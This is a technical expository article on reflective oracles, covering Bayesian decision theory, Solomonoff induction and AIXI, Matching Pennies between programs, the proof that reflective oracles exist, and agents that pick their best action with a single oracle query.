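# Reflective oracles and the Bayesian agent: modelling environments and hypotheses as probabilistic programs

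## What is a perfect Bayesian reasoner, and why can an ordinary program not be one?

A perfect Bayesian reasoner is an idealised decision-maker with a list of possible worlds, a degree of belief (a credence) in each, and a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number for how good it is. It updates its credences by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. It then chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility across the possible worlds, weighted by its credences. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the ideal its classic form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and much of economics, statistics and computer science builds on it. Game theory extends the ideal to several interacting decision-makers. Sugden (1991) notes in a survey of rational choice that game theorists conventionally assume that players maximise expected utility and that this is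 common knowledge among them.

The ideal of a perfect Bayesian reasoner has a problem when a possible world contains another reasoner that is equally powerful. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) traces the problem to an unstated assumption in Savage's framework and proposes a way to keep the ideal.

### The assumption inside the ideal

Savage's own example is a cook making an omelette. Five good eggs are already in a bowl, and the cook is holding a sixth that may be rotten, so there are two possible worlds. The cook has three actions. The utilities in the table are made up for the arithmetic.

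| Action | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette (1) | no omelette (0) |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (0.95) | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (0.75) |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, a good egg wasted (0.78) | five-egg omelette (0.80) |

With a credence of 0.9 that the egg is good, the bowl is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90, the saucer 0.93 and throwing the egg away about 0.78, so the cook should reach for the saucer. At a credence of 0.99 the bowl wins. In general, if P(w) is the credence in world w, o(a, w) the outcome of action a in that world and u the utility function, the expected utility of an action is

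EU(a) = Σ_w P(w) · u(o(a, w))

Evidence changes P but not o, because every cell of the cook's table is already filled in. The cook may be unsure which column is the real one, but knows what every cell contains (or, where the outcome depends on chance, the exact odds). *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the same idea with a video-game player called Alexei, who may not know which game he is playing but knows, for every game it could be, what the screen will show after any sequence of button presses.

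This assumption is harmless with eggs but unrealistic with chess, since nobody has the computing power to work out where each opening move leads. The usual defence is that the ideal is an easily analysed first approximation to agents with limited resources. Fallenstein and colleagues accept this defence where limited computing power is the only obstacle, but they object that some cells in the table stay empty however much computing power the agent has.

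### Programs as hypotheses

Making that claim precise requires a definition of "working out". The standard definition uses the Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer, which follows a finite set of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. A Turing machine can compute anything that an ordinary computer program can.

A hypothesis about the world can then be a program that encodes some laws of physics and a starting state, runs them forward and prints what happened. To fill in a cell of the table, the agent plugs an action into the program and finds out what it prints. If the hypothesis involves chance, the program must be a probabilistic Turing machine, which can flip coins and so has a probability distribution over outputs instead of a single output. An oracle machine can also query an oracle, a black box that returns 0 or 1, and use the answer in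 its computation, even when no program could have computed that answer.

Some programs loop forever, and Turing proved that no program can tell in every case which ones do. If such a decider existed, someone could write a program that runs the decider on the program's own code and then does the opposite, looping if the answer is "halts" and halting if the answer is "loops". The decider would be wrong either way. Logicians call this argument diagonalisation, and nearly all the difficulties with perfect reasoners come from versions of it.

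### Two ideals that stand above their worlds

Ray Solomonoff proposed the best-known ideal predictor in 1964. Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol in an endless string of 0s and 1s, and its hypotheses are all the programs that could be printing the string. A program n bits long starts with weight 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs start with more weight. The probability M(x) that the data begin with the string x is the sum of the weights of all programs whose output begins with x, and the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x). Each observed bit eliminates the programs that got it wrong. If a computable process, possibly a random one, generates the data, the predictions quickly converge on the right probabilities. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a bound on the number of errors. If a predictor that knew the true process would make E errors, Solomonoff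 induction makes at most E plus a term of order √E.

No program can carry out Solomonoff induction. To predict the next bit, the predictor has to determine which of the surviving programs will ever print another bit and which have gone into a loop. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) points out that this requires an oracle for the halting problem. A program can, however, approximate M(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) notes that M therefore belongs to the class of distributions it averages over, if that class is defined as everything a program can approximate in this way. But a prediction is a ratio of two such numbers, and while both approximations are still rising, their ratio can move in either direction. The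 predictor's actual forecasts therefore fall outside the class. The predictor also never learns a world that works out which bit Solomonoff induction gives the lower probability and prints that bit. This does not contradict the convergence theorem, because no program can be such a world.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, adds actions. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are programs that take actions as input and output observations and rewards, and it gives simpler programs more weight. It plans over all the futures these programs allow and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI is a perfect Bayesian reasoner whose hypotheses include every environment a program can simulate.

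AIXI is even harder to compute than Solomonoff's predictor because it must also plan. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI is not limit-computable: no program can keep revising its guess at AIXI's action and be sure to settle eventually on the right one. One reason is that detecting an exact tie between two actions can be beyond any program, even though it doesn't matter which of the tied actions the agent takes. Leike and Hutter also showed that a version of AIXI that only has to come within some small margin of the best action is limit-computable, given a suitable definition of long-run reward. Even that version is too powerful to appear in a world that AIXI considers possible.

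So the first AIXI's list of possible worlds doesn't include a world containing a second AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues observe that in such a world, the usual theorem no longer guarantees that AIXI's predictions converge on the truth. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons and has no reason to think the game is computing him. Demski and Garrabrant describe the agent as made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its environment.

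### Two programs play Matching Pennies

The problem arises even when there is only one hypothesis to consider, as an example from Fallenstein and colleagues shows. In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins a dollar if the choices agree, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic Turing machines with unlimited time and memory, and both know the exact state of the universe when they begin to deliberate, including each other's source code. This is possible because, by Kleene's second recursion theorem, a program can obtain its own source code, so two programs can each contain a description of the other without either description growing forever. Each player is then certain which world it is in, so its table has a single column with two cells, one for heads and one for tails.

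If each player tries to fill them in the obvious way, by running the opponent's code, neither player ever moves. The matcher starts by running the mismatcher, which starts by running the matcher, and so on, so no level of the simulation ever returns an answer.

No method of analysing the code without running it can let both players predict each other correctly and respond sensibly. Suppose one could. Both players are deterministic, so each is certain to play heads or certain to play tails. If their choices match, the mismatcher foresaw the matcher's choice and made the same one anyway, losing a dollar. If their choices differ, the matcher foresaw the mismatcher's choice and failed to match it. In either case, one player knowingly made the losing choice, which contradicts the assumption that both respond sensibly.

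The loop and the contradiction are separate failures. If the rules rewarded both players for matching, "both heads" would be a consistent outcome, yet two programs simulating each other would still run forever. The contradiction depends on the payoffs, but where it arises, no method avoids it. It doesn't require Turing machines, only that each player's choice is fixed in advance and that each player predicts the other correctly and acts on that prediction.

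The economist Ken Binmore recognized this difficulty in *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), which imagines players that are Turing machines and exchange complete descriptions of themselves before the game. In a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, Binmore allows that a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine from its description, can predict the opposing machine. But no machine can do this flawlessly while it is also a player with its own move to make. Binmore took this to be the sense in which perfect rationality is an unattainable ideal.

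Dekel, replying to Binmore in a conference discussion, called the focus on players as machines too restrictive. That may well be right about how economists should model people, but it does not resolve the four-way contradiction. Other economists reached similar obstacles by other routes. Nachbar and Zame, in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, concluded that the theory of repeated games does not become self-contained when every player is a Turing machine, because such a player cannot always find its best reply to another. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, found games in which perfectly rational players who are unsure of each other's payoffs cannot learn to predict their opponents.

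### Why a halting oracle does not help

A player that cannot work out what another program will do could be given a halting oracle, a black box that determines whether any given ordinary program halts. Suppose the matcher has one and the mismatcher is still an ordinary program that always makes a move. The matcher writes a small program that runs the mismatcher, halts if the result is heads and loops forever if it is tails. It then asks the oracle whether this program halts. The matcher now knows the mismatcher's move, so it can copy that move and win the dollar.

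But this again places a strong reasoner outside a weaker world, as with AIXI. Once the mismatcher has a halting oracle too, the matcher must predict a machine that consults an oracle, and a halting oracle only covers machines that don't. A stronger oracle can cover those machines, but not machines that use the stronger oracle itself. Demski and Garrabrant describe the resulting hierarchy, in which type B machines can determine whether type A machines halt, type C machines can do so for types A and B, and no machine can do so for its own type. Mathematicians call this the arithmetical hierarchy, and Leike and Hutter use its levels to measure how uncomputable AIXI is. Moving up the hierarchy doesn't help two players predict each other, since each would have to be at a higher level than the other.

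An oracle cannot always correctly report the outputs of machines that can query it. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor consider the obvious specification, in which the oracle reports 0 if a machine outputs 0, 1 if it outputs 1, and either if the machine loops. This fails for a machine that queries the oracle about its own output and returns the opposite. The oracle always answers, so the machine always halts and the oracle must report its output correctly. But the machine outputs 1 if the oracle answers 0, and 0 if it answers 1, so both answers are wrong.

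### What a solution has to supply

The agent and the possible worlds it considers need to have the same computing power. If the agent is stronger, as AIXI is, its hypotheses exclude worlds containing agents as powerful as itself, and if it is weaker, it cannot calculate the probabilities that each world assigns to its observations.

The agent also has to be an ordinary part of the world. Classical game theory solves Matching Pennies by letting players randomise (each plays heads half the time), but it treats the players as separate from the rest of the world and requires the description of a game to list them explicitly. Fallenstein and colleagues stress that a real-world player is a physical object in the same sense as a rock or a cloud. A reasoner that meets its equals in the real world has no list of players. It has only hypotheses about how the world works, and any other reasoners appear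 in those hypotheses as ordinary parts of the world.

Earlier, Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) had defined an intelligence that its environment computes and can modify. Wyeth and Hutter think that the most extreme version of that proposal, in which the agent is just some bits on the environment's tape, captures all the problems of being embedded in a world but assumes too little to be clearly useful as a theory of intelligence. They view more favourably the version of AIXI that grew out of the 2015 construction, which has the same level of uncomputability as the environments it considers. This version uses a reflective oracle, which answers questions about machines that can use the same oracle. Such a machine could ask the oracle what it will do and then do the opposite, so the oracle avoids contradiction by answering some questions at random.

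## What does the shared oracle answer, and why can it exist?

A reflective oracle answers one kind of question: is the probability that a certain program outputs 1 above or below a given number? The program, M, is an oracle machine that can itself query the same oracle. The number p is a rational between 0 and 1, and the pair (M, p) is the query. Assume for the moment that M halts with probability 1 and always outputs 0 or 1. Fallenstein and colleagues call an oracle O reflective if it meets two conditions on every query:

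- If P(M = 1) > p, then O(M, p) = 1 for certain.
- If P(M = 1) < p, then O(M, p) = 0 for certain.

If P(M = 1) is exactly p, neither condition applies, so the oracle may answer 0, answer 1, or randomize between them with any probability.

P(M = 1) is the probability that M outputs 1 when O answers M's queries, so the oracle has to be right about programs whose behaviour depends on its answers. The two conditions determine which complete tables of answers are valid. They don't provide a way to build a valid table, and it isn't obvious that one exists.

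The oracle answers each call independently at random, even when a program repeats a query exactly, so the probability of the answer 1 for each query fully describes the oracle. Independence also prevents a program from learning another program's random answer by repeating its query. Suppose a player in Matching Pennies chooses its move by making a query that the oracle answers at random. Its opponent can learn only the probability of each move. If repeating the query gave the same answer, the opponent would know the move and win every time.

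### Recovering a probability by binary search

One answer only places P(M = 1) on one side of p, but a program can narrow the range by repeatedly querying the midpoint. For example, if M outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, querying 0.5 and then 0.25 narrows the range to between 0.25 and 0.5.

| Threshold p | Answer | Remaining range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
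| 3/8 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 5/16 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 9/32 | 1 | 0.28125 to 0.3125 |

After n queries the range is 2⁻ⁿ wide, so ten queries bring it below a thousandth. The answers, read in order, are the binary digits of the probability (0.3 is 0.01001… in base two).

Sometimes a threshold equals the probability exactly. If P(M = 1) = 1/2, the oracle may answer the first query either way. If it answers 0, the range becomes 0 to 1/2. Every later threshold is then below 1/2, so every later answer is 1 and the range closes in on 1/2 from below. If the first answer is 1, the range closes in on 1/2 from above. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, note that the search may behave randomly along the way but its limit is always correct. They also note that the search only passes M's description to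 the oracle and never runs M. Two programs can therefore estimate each other's behaviour without simulating each other forever.

However, the search cannot test whether P(M = 1) is exactly p. If the oracle answers 1 when the two are equal, no finite number of queries can distinguish equality from a probability slightly above p.

### The liar machine and the agreeing machine

The obvious way to try to break the oracle is to build a liar machine, M = 1 − O(M, 1/2), which outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer about it. If the oracle answers 1 to this query with probability x, then P(M = 1) = 1 − x.

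- If 1 − x were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1 for certain. Then x = 1 and 1 − x = 0, a contradiction.
- If 1 − x were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 0 for certain. Then x = 0 and 1 − x = 1, another contradiction.
- If 1 − x is exactly 1/2, then x = 1/2. The oracle may randomise here, so nothing goes wrong.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer 1 to this query with probability exactly 1/2. The definition allows any probability at equality, but equality holds for only one value of x.

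The same argument applies to any program that queries the oracle about itself at one threshold p, up to some fixed number of times, and computes its output from the answers. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, independently on each call, the program outputs 1 with probability f(x), where f is a polynomial and therefore continuous. If f(1) ≥ p, the oracle can always answer 1, and if f(0) ≤ p, it can always answer 0. Otherwise f is above p at x = 0 and below p at x = 1, so it equals p somewhere in between, and the oracle can use that x. For example, a machine M that makes the query (M, 1/2) twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are 0 has f(x) = (1 − x)². The oracle must then answer 1 with probability 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29.

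The agreeing machine, M = O(M, 1/2), outputs the oracle's answer, so P(M = 1) equals x, the probability that the oracle answers 1. If x is above 1/2, the conditions require it to be 1, which rules out a value such as 0.7. If x is below 1/2, they require it to be 0. Since x = 1/2 is also consistent, x can be 0, 1/2 or 1, and the machine's code doesn't favour any of these values.

Each of these values belongs to some complete reflective oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues prove a version of their existence theorem in which one can fix the answers to some queries in advance and still find an oracle that meets the two conditions on all the others. We can therefore fix the answers about the agreeing machine in any of the three ways. These answers remain correct when the rest of the table is filled in, because the machine queries the oracle only about itself and so its behaviour doesn't change.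 Wyeth and colleagues give the same argument for any set of machines that make queries only about one another.

Reflective oracles are therefore not unique. There are uncountably many, because adding dummy instructions to the agreeing machine produces infinitely many different programs, each with its own three options. This is why the agent and its world programs have to share one particular oracle. An agent using an oracle that gives the agreeing machine probability 1 would be wrong about a world whose oracle gives it probability 0. Which oracle they share also matters when several agents interact, because it can determine which of several equilibria they play.

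### Why a reflective oracle exists

The intermediate value argument covers one machine with one query about itself. A full oracle has to answer infinitely many queries about machines that refer to each other in every pattern. Fallenstein and colleagues handle all these queries together by treating the oracle as a fixed point. They define a rule that takes a table of guesses and corrects every entry by computing one step ahead. A table that the rule can leave unchanged gives a reflective oracle.

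The table consists of two functions. query(M, p) is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query (M, p), and eval(M) is meant to be the probability that M outputs 1. At the start these can be any numbers between 0 and 1, so eval(M) might be 0.9 even for a machine that immediately outputs 0. A machine's description includes the current contents of its tapes, so after one step of computation it counts as a different machine with its own entry in the table.

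The corrected value of eval(M) depends only on what M does next:

| Next step of M | Corrected eval(M) |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary computation, leading to machine N | eval(N) |
| Coin flip, leading to N with probability r and otherwise to N′ | r · eval(N) + (1 − r) · eval(N′) |
| Query (K, p), leading to N if the answer is 1 and otherwise to N′ | q · eval(N) + (1 − q) · eval(N′), where q = query(K, p) |
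| Halting with output 1 | 1 |
| Halting with output 0 | 0 |

The corrected value of query(M, p) is 1 if eval(M) > p, 0 if eval(M) < p, and any number from 0 to 1 if eval(M) = p. Because the last case allows more than one value, the rule assigns each table a set of permitted corrections.

If a table is among its own permitted corrections, its entries agree with each other one step ahead and, by induction, any number of steps ahead. So for every T, eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within T steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that it outputs 0 within T steps. For a machine that always halts, both bounds converge to P(M = 1) as T grows, so eval(M) = P(M = 1). The rule for query(M, p) then becomes the definition of a reflective oracle.

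The proof that such a table exists uses a fixed-point theorem. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that a continuous function from a solid ball to itself maps at least one point to itself. Kakutani extended it to rules that send each point to a set of points. Because a table has infinitely many entries, the proof needs the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, which Ky Fan published in 1952.

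The space of tables must be convex, which means that any weighted average of two tables is also a table. It must also be compact, which here means that every infinite sequence of tables has a subsequence that converges in every entry. Both conditions hold because every entry is a number from 0 to 1. The set of permitted corrections for each table must be non-empty, convex and closed. It is, because each corrected entry is either one particular number or any number from 0 to 1.

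Finally, the rule must have a closed graph. This means that if a sequence of tables converges to a table A, and permitted corrections of those tables converge to a table B, then B must be a permitted correction of A.

The last requirement holds because the oracle can answer randomly at equality, as the liar machine illustrates. For this machine, the table reduces to a single number x, the probability that the oracle answers 1. The machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − x, so the corrected value of x is 1 when x is below 1/2 and 0 when x is above 1/2. Plotted on a square, the corrected value is a horizontal line along the top that drops to the bottom halfway across. A fixed point is where the graph meets the diagonal, but this graph jumps from top to bottom without meeting it.

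As x approaches 1/2 from below, the corrections all equal 1, so a closed graph must include 1 as a correction at x = 1/2. They all equal 0 as x approaches from above, so the graph must also include 0 there, and convexity then requires every value in between. Letting the oracle randomise at equality allows all of these values. This adds a vertical line at x = 1/2, which crosses the diagonal at height 1/2. The agreeing machine's graph is the mirror image of this one and meets the diagonal at 0, 1/2 and 1.

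For the full table, the corrections to eval are equations, which still hold after taking limits on both sides. For query, suppose eval(M) > p in the limiting table. Then eval(M) > p in every table from some point in the sequence onwards, so the corrections to query in those tables all equal 1, and so does their limit. If eval(M) < p, the same argument gives 0. If eval(M) = p, the rule allows any value, so nothing needs checking. The proof can use sequences because the table has only countably many entries, a technical detail that Wyeth and colleagues add.

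The proof needs eval because P(M = 1), if calculated directly from the oracle's answers, can jump. For example, a machine that repeats a query until the answer is 1 and then outputs 1 will eventually output 1 if the oracle has any positive probability of answering 1, but will run forever if that probability is zero. The proof avoids this jump by looking only one step ahead, so that each corrected value of eval depends continuously on the old entries.

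The theorem guarantees that a reflective oracle exists but gives no method for finding one, though later work found one that is limit-computable. Conversely, Eisenstat (2017), in *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem*, derives Brouwer's theorem from reflective oracles. Eisenstat acknowledges that this proof is circular, because the oracles' existence rests on Kakutani's theorem, which generalises Brouwer's.

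### Machines that may never halt

The original conditions are too demanding for programs that may loop forever. A machine that never outputs anything has P(M = 1) = 0, so the oracle would have to answer 0 at every positive threshold, and thereby reveal something about which machines loop. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore replace the second condition:

- If P(M = 1) > p, then O(M, p) = 1 for certain.
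- If P(M = 0) > 1 − p, then O(M, p) = 0 for certain.

For a machine that always halts, P(M = 0) = 1 − P(M = 1), so these conditions are the same as the original ones. Suppose instead that M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and loops with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.5. The conditions don't constrain its answer for thresholds between those values.

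The existence proof needs no change, because its bounds on eval(M) don't require M to halt. In this example, the bounds put eval(M) between 0.3 and 0.5, and the oracle's answers switch from 1 to 0 at eval(M). If eval(M) is 0.42, a binary search on p converges to 0.42, just as it would for a machine that always halts and outputs 1 with probability 0.42. M's completion then assigns probability 0.42 to 1 and 0.58 to 0. It splits the 0.2 probability that M doesn't halt, adding 0.12 to the probability of 1 and 0.08 to the probability of 0.

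Completion matters most for programs that produce a sequence. Such a program takes the bits so far as input and outputs the next bit. Multiplying the probabilities of successive bits gives the probability of a whole string. If the program sometimes loops, these string probabilities form a semimeasure, meaning that the probabilities of the strings 0 and 1 may add up to less than one, and more probability can be lost with each later bit. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) defines the completion with one switching value for each program and each string of earlier bits. After any such string, the completed probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to one, so the program has a proper probability distribution over infinite sequences.

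Completion depends on the program's code as well as its behaviour. Wyeth and colleagues point out that two machines with identical output probabilities can have different completions. A machine that loops forever without making any queries can have any completion, depending on the reflective oracle. Every probability distribution over sequences, computable or not, is therefore the completion of some machine under some reflective oracle. No single oracle provides all of them, since there are more distributions than programs.

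A program can also generate outputs with the completed probabilities. Eisenstat's method runs the binary search and flips a fair coin after each answer. On heads it outputs that answer, and on tails it goes on to the next query. The answers are binary digits of the switching value q. The method outputs the first digit with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on. These probabilities equal the digits' place values, so the chance of outputting 1 is q. This holds even if q is one of the thresholds and an answer is therefore random, because both possible sequences of digits represent q. The method halts with probability 1, after two queries on average, even if the original machine never halts.

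Eisenstat uses this to compare reflective oracles with ordinary Turing machines. By diagonalisation, no computable function f(i, n) that always halts can list every computable function of n that always halts, since f(n, n) + 1 is never in the list. This argument does not apply to Turing's universal machine, because it sometimes fails to halt. With a reflective oracle, one machine that always halts can reproduce every randomised 0-or-1 function that halts with probability 1. If f now denotes this machine, the list also includes the diagonal function 1 − f(n, n). When n is the diagonal function's own index, it and f(n, n) each output 1 with probability 1/2.

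The oracle does not solve the halting problem. Consider a machine that runs some program and outputs 1 if the program halts. If the program loops, the conditions allow the oracle to answer as if it had halted. The machine that defeats an ordinary halting decider does not rule out the oracle either. Let M query the oracle on (M, 1/2), loop forever if the answer is 1, and output 1 if the answer is 0. The oracle can always answer 1. M then always loops, and neither condition applies to a machine that never outputs anything.

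In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) prove that no oracle machine can decide halting with every reflective oracle. If one could, running it with a limit-computable reflective oracle would make it possible to calculate, to within 1/3, the probability that this oracle answers 1 to a given query. A new liar machine could then calculate this probability for a query about itself and do the opposite. Because this liar is deterministic, the oracle would have to answer 0 or 1 with certainty, and either answer would be wrong. An ordinary liar machine cannot do this because it receives only the oracle's random answers, not their probabilities.

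### Longer outputs and larger alphabets

The earliest version of the oracle gave useful answers only about machines that halt no matter how the oracle behaves. *Multibit reflective oracles* (Fallenstein, 2015) dropped this restriction and allowed queries about whole strings. Its oracle answers whether the probability that a machine M's output begins with a given string is above or below a threshold. If M stops producing bits partway through, the oracle fills in the rest from an arbitrary but fixed distribution. Fallenstein wanted this version for predictors that consider every program as a hypothesis, including programs that stop producing output.

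A follow-up post, *Single-bit reflective oracles are enough*, shows how to keep the simpler oracle. The machine takes all the bits so far as input and outputs only the next one. The probability of the string 101 is the probability of 1, times the probability of 0 after 1, times the probability of 1 after 10. Binary search recovers each factor from queries about a single bit. Later papers, including Kusum's, use this form, in which a query contains a machine, the string so far and a threshold.

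Leike and colleagues loosened the definition in 2016. In the example with the gap between 0.3 and 0.5, their definition allows a separate answer at each threshold in the gap, and all of these answers may be random. The answers may then have no single switching point, and a binary search can end at a different place each time. Leike and colleagues use the average end point as the completed probability.

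This works for two symbols but does not extend easily to more. Suppose a machine never halts and its possible outputs are a, b and c. Under the looser rule, the oracle could answer as if each symbol had probability 0.9, for a total of 2.7. Two symbols avoid this problem because the probability of 0 is defined as one minus the probability of 1.

Wyeth and colleagues therefore require a "step" oracle. For every machine and input, each symbol must have a single switching value at least as high as the probability that the machine outputs that symbol, and these values must add up to one. The oracle in the 2015 existence proof already had a single switching value for each machine, eval(M), although the conditions stated for non-halting machines did not require it. For a larger alphabet, eval(M) becomes a probability distribution over the symbols. The proof otherwise changes little, because the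 set of all such distributions is again compact and convex. Wyeth and colleagues also allow symbols of different types, so one oracle can complete a program for an agent to a distribution over actions and a program for a world to a distribution over observations.

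## How does one program hold all the agent's hypotheses, and how does the agent choose with it?

Fallenstein and colleagues begin their construction with a world small enough to write on one line. It contains an agent whose program, A, outputs 0 or 1. The agent receives $20 if A outputs 0 and $15 if A outputs 1:

W() = $20 if A() = 0, and $15 otherwise

W is an oracle machine that simulates this world and returns a description of what happened, here an amount of money. (The empty brackets mean that a program takes no input.) The agent's program A is part of W's code, and W runs A when the agent has to act.

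Running W only reveals the outcome of the action that A actually outputs. To choose, the agent has to compare that outcome with the outcome of the other action. The construction therefore needs a second program, W_A(a), which is W with the agent's output replaced by an action a:

W_A(a) = $20 if a = 0, and $15 otherwise

The two programs satisfy the equation W() = W_A(A()), because replacing the agent's output with the same output changes nothing.

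In a larger world, the agent might be a robot in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change state step by step under one fixed rule. The rule may involve chance and may use the oracle's answers. W runs the whole grid, including the robot. W_A(1) runs the same grid but sets the signal leaving the robot's decision-making component to 1, whatever the component computed. The robot's motors and anything they push then follow the ordinary rule.

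Let u be the agent's utility function over outcomes, and let EU(a) be the average of u(W_A(a)) over all the coin flips and random oracle answers possible during a run. The agent's program should output an action with the highest EU, and any such action will do if several tie. This is the rule of causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it causes.

### One program for many hypotheses

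An agent that is unsure about the laws of physics or the initial state of the world has many world programs instead of one. Each world program H encodes one hypothesis, and the agent has a credence P(H) in it. The combined world program W turns these into a single program. It first draws a world program at random, using the credences as probabilities, and then runs the program it drew. W_A(a) makes the same kind of draw and then runs the chosen program with the agent's output replaced by a. Its average utility is

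EU(a) = Σ_H P(H) · EU_H(a)

where EU_H(a) is the expected utility of action a if H is true. This is the formula for the cook with the sixth egg, except that a program now does the work of the table. The input a selects a row, the random draw selects a column, and running the program fills in the cell.

W_A(a) draws a world using the same credences whatever the action a is. An action can therefore change what happens in a world, but not which world the program draws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference between evidence and influence with a coin of unknown bias. Heads on the first toss is evidence that the second toss will also be heads, but doesn't cause it. An agent that treated its own action as evidence about the world would use different credences for different actions.

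Philosophers had arrived at the same formula in a different way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, David Lewis defined a dependency hypothesis as a maximally specific proposition about how the things an agent cares about depend causally on what it does now. Lewis calculated expected utility by averaging over these hypotheses, weighting each by the agent's credence in it. A world program with a place to insert the action is a dependency hypothesis written as code. Brian Skyrms's version adds an inner average over whatever the action can influence, which corresponds to averaging over the coin flips that a world program makes after the draw.

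The prior is part of W, not the oracle, so two agents can use the same oracle even if they disagree about how likely each hypothesis is or have different values. Meulemans and colleagues, who later built embedded Bayesian agents on reflective oracles, point out that one oracle can support agents with different priors in the same world.

### What the construction assumes

An oracle machine must be able to sample the prior. With finitely many hypotheses and rational credences, this takes a few coin flips, because the machines in the 2015 paper can flip a coin with any rational probability of heads. With an infinite list of hypotheses with credences c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on, W can go through them in order. It picks the first with probability c₁. If it doesn't pick that one, it picks the second with probability c₂/(1 − c₁), then the third with probability c₃/(1 − c₁ − c₂), and continues until it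 has picked one. Since the credences add up to one, it stops with probability 1.

These probabilities don't have to be rational numbers. Kusum notes that if a program with oracle access can calculate the probabilities of a 0-or-1 choice to any accuracy, another such program can make the choice with exactly those probabilities and halt with probability 1.

The utility function is a lookup table whose entries are rational numbers between 0 and 1, so the machine can use them directly as coin probabilities. Utilities can be rescaled to fit this range without changing the ranking of actions, by adding a constant to all of them and multiplying them all by the same positive number. In the small world, for instance, $20 could have utility 1 and $15 utility 0.75. Because the table has a finite number of rows, a world program has to report its history in one of finitely many ways.

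Finally, W_A(0) and W_A(1) must halt with probability 1 and return an outcome that appears in the table. A hypothesis about an endless universe therefore has to stop its simulation at some point and return an outcome based on what has happened by then. The world can contain other agents and still halt, even though simulating a reasoner can take forever, because each agent in this construction makes one query to the oracle and then acts.

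### Why the agent cannot simulate its way to an answer

The agent could estimate EU(1) by running W_A(1) many times and averaging the utilities. This works in the $20 world, but it fails if the world also contains a second agent that chooses in the same way. Each agent then simulates the other without end, like the two programs in Matching Pennies, and neither obtains a sample.

Binary search avoids the loop. A machine that runs W_A(a) and then outputs 1 with probability u(W_A(a)) has an overall probability EU(a) of outputting 1. Searching on that probability therefore narrows EU(a) to as small a range as the agent likes. The agent could do this for both actions and stop once the two ranges no longer overlap. But if the actions are equally good, the ranges always overlap and the agent never acts.

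Fallenstein and colleagues get around both problems by giving the oracle the comparison itself. They define a machine E that runs W_A once with each action and then flips a biased coin:

E() = flip((u(W_A(1)) − u(W_A(0)) + 1)/2)

Here flip(p) returns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The difference between the two utilities lies between −1 and 1, so adding 1 and halving always gives a valid probability. It is 1/2 when the two outcomes are equally good and higher when the outcome of action 1 is better. The agent's whole program is then a single query:

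A() = O(E, 1/2)

The agent passes E's description to the oracle and outputs the answer without running E, so it always halts, even when the actions tie. In the $20 world, with utilities 1 and 0.75, E outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. Since this is below 1/2, a reflective oracle must answer 0, and the agent takes the $20.

The definitions can be circular, because A refers to E, E contains W_A, and W_A may contain another agent whose program refers to A. Kleene's recursion theorem allows this, just as it allowed the two players of Matching Pennies to have each other's source code.

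### Why the query gives the best action

O meets the two conditions of a reflective oracle on the query (E, 1/2) if and only if A() = O(E, 1/2) returns an action that maximises utility (Theorem 3.1 of the 2015 paper).

For the proof, note first that E halts with probability 1, because both runs of W_A do. Its probability of outputting 1 is the average of the coin's bias over everything that can happen in the two runs:

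P(E = 1) = (EU(1) − EU(0) + 1)/2

This is above 1/2 exactly when EU(1) is greater than EU(0), and below 1/2 exactly when EU(1) is smaller. That leaves three cases.

| Case | P(E = 1) | Answer a reflective oracle must give | Action a maximiser must take |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU(1) > EU(0) | above 1/2 | 1 for certain | 1 for certain |
| EU(1) < EU(0) | below 1/2 | 0 for certain | 0 for certain |
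| EU(1) = EU(0) | exactly 1/2 | 0 or 1, possibly at random | 0 or 1, possibly at random |

The last two columns agree in every row, and the agent's action is the oracle's answer, so one requirement is met exactly when the other is. This proves the theorem in both directions.

EU(0) and EU(1) may depend on the oracle, since the world can contain machines that query it. The proof requires only that both have definite values once the oracle's answers are fixed, so it works without calculating them.

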